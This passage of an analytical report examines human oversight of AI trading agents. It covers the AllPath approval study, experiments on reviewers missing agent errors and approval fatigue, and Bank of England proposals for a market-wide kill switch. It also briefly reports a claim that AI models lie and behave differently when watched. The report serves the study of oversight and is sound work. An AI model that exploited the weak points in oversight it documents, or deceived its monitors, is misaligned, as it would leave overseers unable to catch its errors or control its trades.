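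The first check stops one approved change from undoing another, a mistake that a reviewer could easily miss. Suppose a strategy sells if the price falls below $140, and two proposals are waiting. One raises that level to $150. The other changes a buying rule, but its copy of the file still contains the $140 level. If Zhang approved them in that order without the check, the second would restore the old level. With the check, the code rejects the second proposal because the file has changed since the proposal was made.

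### Two and a half weeks with approval

From 11 to 27 August, the nightly review produced six proposals. Zhang approved four and rejected two.

The first proposal fixed a serious error in the Nvidia strategy. Some buying rules applied only while the position was below a cap of 12, meaning 12 percent of the account. But the software measured positions as fractions, so a position worth half the account counted as 0.5, and the cap could never block a purchase. The model detected the mismatch and proposed caps of 0.16 and 0.2. Zhang and Li argue that a backtest, a trial on past prices, could not have revealed the error. A simpler test could have revealed it by checking whether the rule blocked further buying at a 50 percent position.

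The model made the two rejected proposals after chip shares had risen too high for the rules for buying on a dip to apply. Both were to buy closer to the market price, and one was also to raise the cap on the position. Both passed the code checks. Zhang rejected them because he saw the rally as a temporary upswing in a cyclical industry, and the paper does not show whether he was right. He did not write down his reasons until 12 September, more than two weeks after the second rejection.

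Zhang took a median of 8.8 hours to decide, with a range from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours. The delay usually mattered little, because US shares stop regular trading at 4 p.m. and resume at 9:30 the next morning. It mattered more when an order needed approval during the trading day. The agent recorded delays of about 20 to 120 minutes on volatile shares in one of its notes. An order to sell Micron shares above $1,050 executed at $1,038, about 1.1 percent lower.

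### Five weeks without approval

From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, 56 nightly rule changes took effect, each within about two minutes. The code checks rejected none of them. Over the same period, Zhang approved 53 of 57 proposals from the chat model and rejected one, while newer drafts replaced the other three. The high approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully he read the proposals, since he had probably asked for many of the changes himself.

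If Zhang had rejected nightly proposals at the same rate as before, he would have turned down about 19 of the 56. But that rate is based on only six decisions, too few for a reliable estimate. They are consistent with a rejection rate between about 4 and 78 percent, or between 2 and 44 of the 56 changes.

The changes did not consistently raise or lower risk. Four moved a stop-loss closer to the market price and five moved one further away. The agent also added 19 rules, and Zhang later removed 11 of them through the chat model, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were the same rule for exiting options, which the agent added to four strategies on 31 August and Zhang removed from all four on 8 September. The 11 removals therefore represent at most eight separate judgements, and the four made on 8 September strongly influence the median.

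A removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad, because Zhang may have been reorganising the strategy. He never restored the old value of a condition the agent had edited. The edits may have been better than the new rules, or just harder to notice.

Zhang and Li interpret the removals as delayed oversight rather than a loss of oversight. That is reasonable for the files, but later review can't undo a trade. The four options rules were in force for at least four full trading days, long enough for the sentinel to check each one about 26 to 104 times. The paper doesn't report whether any of the rules fired.

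One compromise would let edits take effect automatically but hold new rules for approval. Only 16 of the 56 changes added rules, so Zhang would have had about three to review each week. Those would have included all 11 of the rules he later removed, and the agent could not have traded on them without his approval.

### Why the two periods are hard to compare

The periods came one after the other, and the market changed between them. A stronger test would have randomly assigned each night's proposals to approval or automatic use. Zhang was the only operator and helped analyse his own decisions. He had no money at stake in the practice account, and people may review more carefully, or more anxiously, when they do.

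The record is limited to seven and a half weeks and 119 proposed rule changes. There is even less evidence about order approval, because only 12 orders went through the queue, and Zhang approved 11 of them. Zhang and Li don't report the account's returns or claim that either arrangement was safer. Their study is better evidence of the kinds of problems each check can catch than of how often it will catch them.

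### A loss limit that reduces autonomy

In the second period, AllPath had a safeguard based on drawdown, the fall in an account's value from its highest point. If the drawdown passed a set limit, nightly rule changes would need approval again. With a 10 percent limit, for example, an account that had peaked at $100,000 would trigger this requirement by falling below $90,000. Changes would still need approval if the account recovered to $98,000, because only a person can reset the limit.

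The existing rules keep trading after the limit trips. Unlike a kill switch, this lets stop-losses continue to protect the account while someone investigates, but a faulty rule also stays active until someone finds it. AllPath similarly exempts sales that close options positions from its caps on order value, because a cap that blocked them could trap the account in a losing position.

Drawdown is also an indirect measure of whether the agent's changes are sound. A market-wide fall could trigger the limit even when nothing is wrong with the rules, and a rising market could hide a bad rule for weeks. The account never reached the limit, so the limit's usefulness is untested.

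### Four strategies that nobody was watching

The sentinel monitors only strategies whose status is "active". All four of AllPath's live strategies once stayed marked "draft" for days, so their stop-losses were not armed and a fall in price would not have triggered a sale. Every page displayed the strategies as usual, and Zhang eventually found the problem by hand.

The code checks could not catch the problem, because "draft" is a valid status. The agent could not have fixed it either, because the safeguard that stops it from turning monitoring off also stops it from turning it on. Zhang added a permanent "not monitored" label and a line showing when the sentinel last ran. An automatic alert for any position without an active stop-loss would be safer, because it wouldn't depend on someone looking at the page.

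In another incident, the broker's system returned a success code without an order number. AllPath recorded five nonexistent orders as submitted and marked their rules as used, so the rules could not fire again until Zhang re-armed them. He found the error by reading the trading journal. He also lost 17 hours because the screen mislabeled the time of a Monday afternoon order as its fill time, when the order had filled on Tuesday morning.

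| Check | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Outdated drafts, an unusable price from a data feed | Unmonitored strategies, orders that did not exist |
| Nightly review by the model | Position caps that could never apply | Problems with new rules that Zhang later removed, if they were mistakes |
| Zhang's approval | Purchases that conflicted with his view of the market | Faults outside the proposals he was reviewing |
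| Zhang's own reading of the records | Unmonitored strategies, orders that did not exist | Nothing recorded, but finding the unmonitored strategies took days |

Testing before release found more problems than any of these checks did. Zhang and Li list 20 problems, and a reviewer told to attack the software found 13 of them before the code went live.

### What an approval screen has to show

AllPath's order approval screen shows the price that triggered the rule, the current price, the difference between them, the estimated number of shares and whether the market is open. In the demonstration data, a rule to buy $2,000 of AMD shares below $155 was triggered at $154.62. By the time the screen appeared, the price had risen 6.2 percent to $164.15. A person who saw only "buy $2,000 of AMD" might approve the purchase without knowing that the price was now above the rule's limit.

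For a rule change, the screen compares the proposed file with the current one, warns if the file has changed since the model wrote the proposal, and shows the model's reasons. Those reasons can help or mislead a reviewer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two index fund providers, one of which was always worse for the amount they were investing. A chatbot that promoted the worse provider reduced correct choices by 29.3 percentage points compared with no advice. The effect was no weaker when participants learned that a bank provided the chatbot and had an interest in their choice. An approval screen could therefore show the change and its consequences before the model's reasons.

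Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the design of the screen matters. Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 actions by a simulated office agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent attached a file built from the raw invoices. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

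| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

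People approved fewer forbidden actions when they saw more information, but the advantage of the last screen over the full log could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions. They might do worse in ordinary use, where bad proposals are much rarer.

### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people become so used to requests that they approve them without looking closely. This may have happened with Citigroup's pop-ups. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety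 Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability of agents. It also notes Microsoft's proposal to send people only the actions that are uncertain or have a larger impact.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people catch mistakes that automatic checks miss. AllPath's code checks would similarly miss a well-formed but unwise rule. In the study, 36 people used an AI agent to write short programs, some of which passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would do little to reveal missed mistakes.

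A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Setting rules in advance may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40 percent of these extra actions, or 32 percent excluding a phone call to the airport that most of them may have found useful. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of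 the extra actions they were asked about.

None of these three experiments involved trading. The closest evidence from finance is *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 27 bankers had the final say on which personal loans to recommend as investments. After seeing the AI's risk rating, the bankers departed from its recommendation in 30 percent of cases. Their final advice was about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Who Leads the Trade?* did use a trading simulator, with 88 people. Participants took less responsibility after losses and saw the algorithm as more influential, but the study did not measure whether they caught the algorithm's mistakes.

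A firm can measure this for its own reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also recommends planting wrong proposals that software will block even if someone approves them. AllPath's records cover approval times and rejections, but Zhang and Li don't report planting any wrong proposals. Someone other than Zhang would have to plant them, because he would recognise his own.

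## The Bank of England's idea of a market-wide kill switch

People miss many mistakes even when they review one agent's actions one at a time, and nobody could review every action in a market full of agents. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, addressed this problem in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech she gave on 30 June 2026 at a European Central Bank forum in Sintra, Portugal. She said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", and she raised the idea of a safeguard that could stop trading across a whole market if AI models went wrong.

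### What Breeden said

Breeden said that simulations could explore whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough, whether the agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need new guardrails. Those guardrails would resemble circuit breakers or kill switches and would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She did not propose a kill switch, and she named no trigger, operator or timetable. She also did not specify whether everyone would have to stop trading or only AI systems.

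She said that current regulatory frameworks were not built with autonomous agents in mind and that better governance and accountability "may be needed". According to now財經's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), she compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched, and said that regulators need a human to be responsible for the model.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), had already examined how firms' AI models might threaten financial stability (*Monsters in the deep?*, Hall, 2024). The FPC watches for risks to the whole financial system. In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Les Commons, MNI, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank and the FCA of a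 "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden rejected the charge in a letter that April, writing that the Bank was already running simulations and would test for herding, in which many traders buy or sell the same thing at once (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

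### From June to November 2026

Since the speech, the Bank has mostly discussed other dangers of AI. Its July stability report gave more prominence to AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to the banking trade association UK Finance (2026). Breeden had also called cyber risk her most immediate concern.

On 30 September, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, published an article about the most advanced AI models in general. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* reports that he wanted rigorous testing of models before and after release, so that people could intervene effectively (Ingham, 2026). The trade publication Central Banking ran a story that day headlined *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026), but the intervention Bailey described was different from halting a stock market.

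In November, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Two weeks later, the FPC published its own assessment. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee considered the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, and wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. The article doesn't mention a market-wide switch, so the idea appears not to have advanced since Breeden discussed it in June.

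### How limits can hold while the market falls

The limits at a single firm protect that firm. They do much less about many firms making the same trade.

Suppose 20 funds own the same shares, and each lets an AI agent sell up to $40 million of them in any ten minutes. Every $100 million of net selling lowers the price by 1 percent. If the agents interpret a worrying headline differently, eight might sell $30 million each, six might buy $30 million each and six might do nothing. Net sales would be $60 million, and the price would fall 0.6 percent.

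If the agents run on similar models and each decides to sell $30 million, sales total $600 million and the price falls 6 percent, even though every fund has used only 75 percent of its limit. A price collar would not help if it compared each order with the latest price, because that price is falling too. To keep the worst fall to 1 percent, each fund would have to limit its sales to $5 million, which would obstruct normal trading on days when the agents disagree.

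The agents might then treat the fall as another reason to sell. A second round of the same size would take the total fall to about 12 percent, though a circuit breaker set at 7 percent would stop trading early in that round.

How much the market moves depends on how closely the agents' decisions agree. Suppose each of the 20 agents is equally likely to buy or sell $30 million, and the correlation between any two agents' decisions is ρ. It is 0 if they decide independently and 1 if they always do the same. The typical gap between total purchases and total sales (its root mean square) is:

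gap = $30 million × √(20 + 380ρ)

| Correlation (ρ) | Typical gap | Typical price move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $134 million | 1.3 percent |
| 0.1 | $228 million | 2.3 percent |
| 0.5 | $435 million | 4.3 percent |
| 1 | $600 million | 6 percent |

Weak agreement matters more when there are many small agents. If 200 agents traded $3 million each, independent decisions would mostly cancel out and leave a gap of $42 million. If their decisions had a correlation of 0.1, the gap would be $194 million. This matters for retail brokers, where each account is tiny but thousands may use the same model. No firm can calculate the correlation from its own records, since it doesn't see what other firms' agents decided.

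Agents can also disrupt a market by leaving it together. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry-led body for wholesale markets, describes a hypothetical case with two large dealers in corporate bonds. Each uses an agent that learns from the results of its own trades and adjusts its prices with little human input. If both agents react to the same event by withdrawing their offers to buy, the price can drop sharply even though neither has sold much. An agent may then treat the effect of its own trading as new information and trade faster, which pushes the price further.

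Agents built on the same model won't necessarily behave alike, because their owners give them different instructions, data and amounts of money. Barton and colleagues' first fleet made 441 purchases in one minute, against an average of about ten actions a minute. The agents may have reached the same conclusion, or their shared software may have activated many of them at the same time.

### Project Logos

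To find out what makes agents herd, the Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. In their simulation, described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), LLM agents manage investment portfolios in an artificial market, while other simulated managers follow fixed rules. The researchers will compare how the two kinds of manager interpret information, divide their money among assets and respond to constraints over time.

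The comparison matters because rule-based managers can herd too. If both groups sold together after the same news, the cause might be the news or the market's design. If only the LLM agents did, the researchers would have more reason to suspect the models. A summary sheet for BIS's *Project Logos* also lists plans to study how stress amplifies shared behaviour and to explore interventions, which could include a market-wide stop.

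The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results. The planned outputs are a proof of concept and a report. One useful experiment would be to run 20 agents on a single model, then spread them over five models and measure how much the correlation falls. Another would keep the model the same and vary the owners' instructions. If different instructions were enough to make agents disagree, regulators would have less reason to worry about a few suppliers dominating the market.

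Because the agents act as portfolio managers, the project should provide more evidence about which assets AI agents hold than about how orders interact within seconds, which the flash crash depended on. Its results could also become outdated when a supplier changes its model. Members of the AI Consortium, a group from finance, technology and universities that advises the Bank and the FCA, said suppliers often do this at short notice (Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

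The Bank has also run exercises in which market participants respond to a crisis over several rounds and learn what the others did. Breeden said that AI should change how the Bank does this work. The Bank could, for instance, ask firms to enter their actual agents, which would test the instructions and limits they use.

### What would trigger the switch

Herding can happen without the "faulty" AI models Breeden spoke of, since each agent in the example may be doing exactly what its owner wants. According to Business Quarter, the FPC warned in November that agents working as intended could still drain money from the system or make prices more volatile.

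It is also hard to establish a fault in time. US regulators' staff took almost five months to publish their explanation of the 2010 flash crash, and researchers were still arguing about it years later. A switch meant to work within minutes would need a trigger that software can measure or one person can judge quickly.

| Possible trigger | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A sharp price fall | Seconds | It also stops trading after real bad news |
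| AI agents' orders nearly all on one side | Seconds, if venues can identify them | The agents may have good reasons to sell |
| A supplier's report of a faulty model | Minutes to hours | It misses herding without a fault |
| A regulator's judgement | Minutes to hours | The fall may already be over |

A price trigger would be the simplest, but exchanges already have circuit breakers that respond to prices. A new one would be useful only if it acted earlier or covered markets without a common breaker. UK government bonds, known as gilts, may be one such market because dealers trade most of them directly with customers instead of on an exchange. In October 2025, Hall mentioned closer links between sectors such as gilt trading as a potential risk.

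Acting earlier means more false alarms. At the rate in Wang and Saxena's simulation, their automatic halt would stop one model's agents about 20 times in an eight-and-a-half-hour London trading day, in a single share and without any shock. Their less sensitive trigger would stop them about 13 times. A real market has more varied traders, so the rate might be lower, but a false alarm across a whole market would interrupt thousands of firms.

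### Who would decide

Hall told members of parliament that if the Bank saw something worrying, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to their regulators. That process suits a risk that builds up over months, but it would be far too slow in a crash, given that Tyler Capital's staff took almost 30 minutes to stop a system they ran themselves.

At the AI Consortium's February 2026 meeting, members discussed how AI could shorten decision times so much that kill switches, circuit breakers and the usual escalation procedures would struggle to keep up. The economist Jon Danielsson makes a related argument about financial crises. When one starts, banks and funds have to choose between staying in the market and getting out, and those that get out first usually lose least. AI systems reading the same signals could all make that choice almost immediately, so a crisis that once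 took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. Central banks would then have little time to meet before offering emergency loans, and might need to provide support automatically under rules set in advance. Danielsson also doubts that authorities could safely switch AI off in a crisis, because they may not know how the financial system would work without it.

Danielsson is mainly concerned about what AI could do as it spreads. Today's LLM trading agents are slow enough that a wave of selling could take several rounds to build, which might give regulators time to notice it. But conventional algorithms would react to the falling price within fractions of a second, so they could continue a fall that the agents started.

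Stopping trading automatically and having a person decide when to restart it would suit these speeds better than a switch that an official must trigger. It would also fit Breeden's view that a person must remain responsible, since someone would still have to set the threshold in advance and answer for a false alarm. Setting the threshold is a political choice as well as a technical one, because a halt that protects long-term investors may prevent a trader from exiting a losing position.

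The stop would need agreement among venues and probably among countries. If a halt in London blocked AI orders for shares that also trade in New York, agents could sell them in New York instead, much as orders moved between US venues in the flash crash. Breeden called for more international cooperation on AI in general, including through the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from major economies.

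### Telling AI orders from other orders

Stopping only AI trading would require identifying which orders come from AI, and many would be hard to classify. The FMSB places trading techniques on a spectrum from simple statistics to generative AI and notes that people disagree about whether some machine learning counts as AI. One of its examples is an execution algorithm that uses AI to forecast prices and volumes but conventional code to split and schedule orders. Another is a currency dealer that uses a language model to turn news into a signal several steps before any order. Stopping every system that uses any AI could shut down much of ordinary electronic trading.

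A narrower definition might cover only orders that an AI system chose, but a sale that an agent recommends and a person types in looks like any other order. Twenty fund managers who asked the same chatbot for advice could herd as strongly as 20 agents. MiFID II already requires firms to record which person or algorithm was responsible for an order's investment decision and its execution, but an algorithm's code number doesn't show whether the algorithm uses AI.

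Firms would also have a reason to avoid the AI label. If a venue could cancel AI orders in a crisis, a fund might have its AI agent write a simple trading rule and let conventional code send the order. AllPath already works roughly this way, though for ordinary reasons rather than to avoid a label.

Agents' trades are easier to identify at retail brokers. Robinhood keeps them in separate accounts, so it could pause all of them without touching customers' own orders. Regulators could ask other brokers to do the same and start with a switch limited to those accounts. According to Business Quarter, the FPC has said that financial institutions will need to establish which system began a transaction, on whose behalf and with what authority. A common label with those details would help investigators after an accident, even if nobody used it to stop trading.

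Another possibility is to cut off the model itself. If one supplier's faulty update caused the selling, the supplier could suspend its service to trading firms. This would address the source of the problem without anyone having to sort through orders, but open orders would remain in the market, and firms running a copy of the model on their own computers could keep using it.

### What happens when the agents stop

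Stopping AI agents would help only if they were adding to the fall. Suppose the agents are selling a net $350 million and everyone else is buying a net $50 million. On the earlier assumption about prices, the market falls 3 percent, and stopping the agents would remove the net selling. Now suppose the agents are buying a net $200 million and everyone else is selling a net $400 million. The market falls 2 percent, but stopping the agents would make it fall 4 percent.

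A price trigger could fire in either case. The danger would grow if AI agents became important market makers, because the switch would then remove many standing offers to buy when sellers needed them most. Limiting the agents might work better than stopping them. A venue could let them place offers to buy while slowing or capping their sales, although this would also block sales that were part of a hedge.

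A market-wide kill switch would disrupt more hedges than a single firm's, because it would stop many firms halfway through a trade at the same moment. If it covered shares but not futures, a fund could adjust only one side of its position. A stop that applied only to AI would at least let people finish the hedges by hand, but only at firms that had kept enough traders who know how to do it.

Members of the AI Consortium also warned that a kill switch could shut down a system and unintentionally impede payments across the financial system. The risk depends on where the switch acts. Blocking orders at an exchange leaves payment systems running, but cutting off a model or an agent platform could also disable the tools that a firm uses to move cash. After a large fall, investors in futures have to pay their losses promptly, often the same day, so a firm that could not move its cash could default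 even if it had the money. Blocking orders at venues therefore seems safer than turning off the AI.

### Is the danger overstated?

Some members of the AI Consortium asked whether AI poses any new risk compared with other algorithmic trading. The flash crash supports their doubt, because conventional software and ordinary traders caused it without AI. Traders have always followed the same news and copied one another. On this view, regulators should improve existing circuit breakers and order limits. But the consortium also noted two differences: an AI system may respond differently to the same input, and it can spread the same behaviour on a larger scale. The minutes record members' opinions and do not represent the Bank's policy.

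The most detailed case against alarm comes from the FMSB, which based its February 2026 review on discussions with its members. It describes AI in wholesale trading mostly as a component of larger systems:

- Support tools summarise research or turn a client's message into a trade ticket.
- Input models forecast prices, volumes or the supply of buyers and sellers. This is the most commonly cited use.
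- AI in the system's logic may choose a venue or split a parent order.

As far as practitioners knew in February, firms were not using generative AI directly to trade. People could intervene in the systems that did use AI, and limits on price, size and risk were separate from the models. The FMSB therefore judged that systemic risk was limited at the time. It said this would change if AI traded without human supervision or became part of the controls.

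That is a reasonable description of professional trading at the time, but the FMSB's members have an interest in avoiding new rules. The review also covers wholesale markets, and Robinhood opened its first agents to retail customers three months later. The sums there are still small. In the wider industry, a survey by the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026 found that firms were already giving agents some freedom to act, as Business Quarter reports:

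| Use of agents | Share of firms answering the full survey |
|---|---|
| Support for decisions under human control | 80 percent |
| Actions within defined restrictions | 46 percent |
| Conditional autonomy | 22 percent |
| Broad autonomy | 2 percent |

The survey covers financial services generally, so an agent it counts may handle customer questions or paperwork and never place a trade. The survey doesn't contradict the FMSB's account, but it suggests that AI has started to move from giving advice to taking action.

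The FMSB is less convincing on herding. It argues that correlated trading is a familiar problem that firms already address when they validate, monitor and test their models. But a firm can validate its own agent perfectly and learn nothing about how a competitor's agent will respond to the same headline. Each firm's limits do cap the damage. In the example, the 20 funds could sell at most $800 million in ten minutes. Nobody chooses that total, though, and it rises whenever another fund starts trading.

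The FMSB's advice on supervision is stronger. It expects practical limits on how well firms can explain complex models' decisions, so it wants them to monitor what the models produce. A firm can check whether a price forecast was accurate, or block an order that is too large, without understanding the model's reasoning. The FMSB also wants firms to validate that a model gives the same output under equivalent conditions, a standard that would be hard to meet with many LLM agents.

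For each market-facing agent, the FMSB wants one person to own the code and another to be responsible for how the business uses it. Those people need alerts, useful data and a way to intervene. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, has also called for visible human oversight. Neither requires a person to approve every order, so both are compatible with Breeden's remark about the human in the loop. However, an owner who can stop one firm's agent cannot see what the other 19 are doing.

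International work has so far focused on what each institution should do. On 10 June 2026, the FSB opened a consultation on 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, covering areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. These practices could reduce the number of faulty agents that reach the market. Regulators would need to compare the remaining agents' behaviour across firms to measure how alike the agents are, ideally before deciding whether a market-wide switch is worth building.
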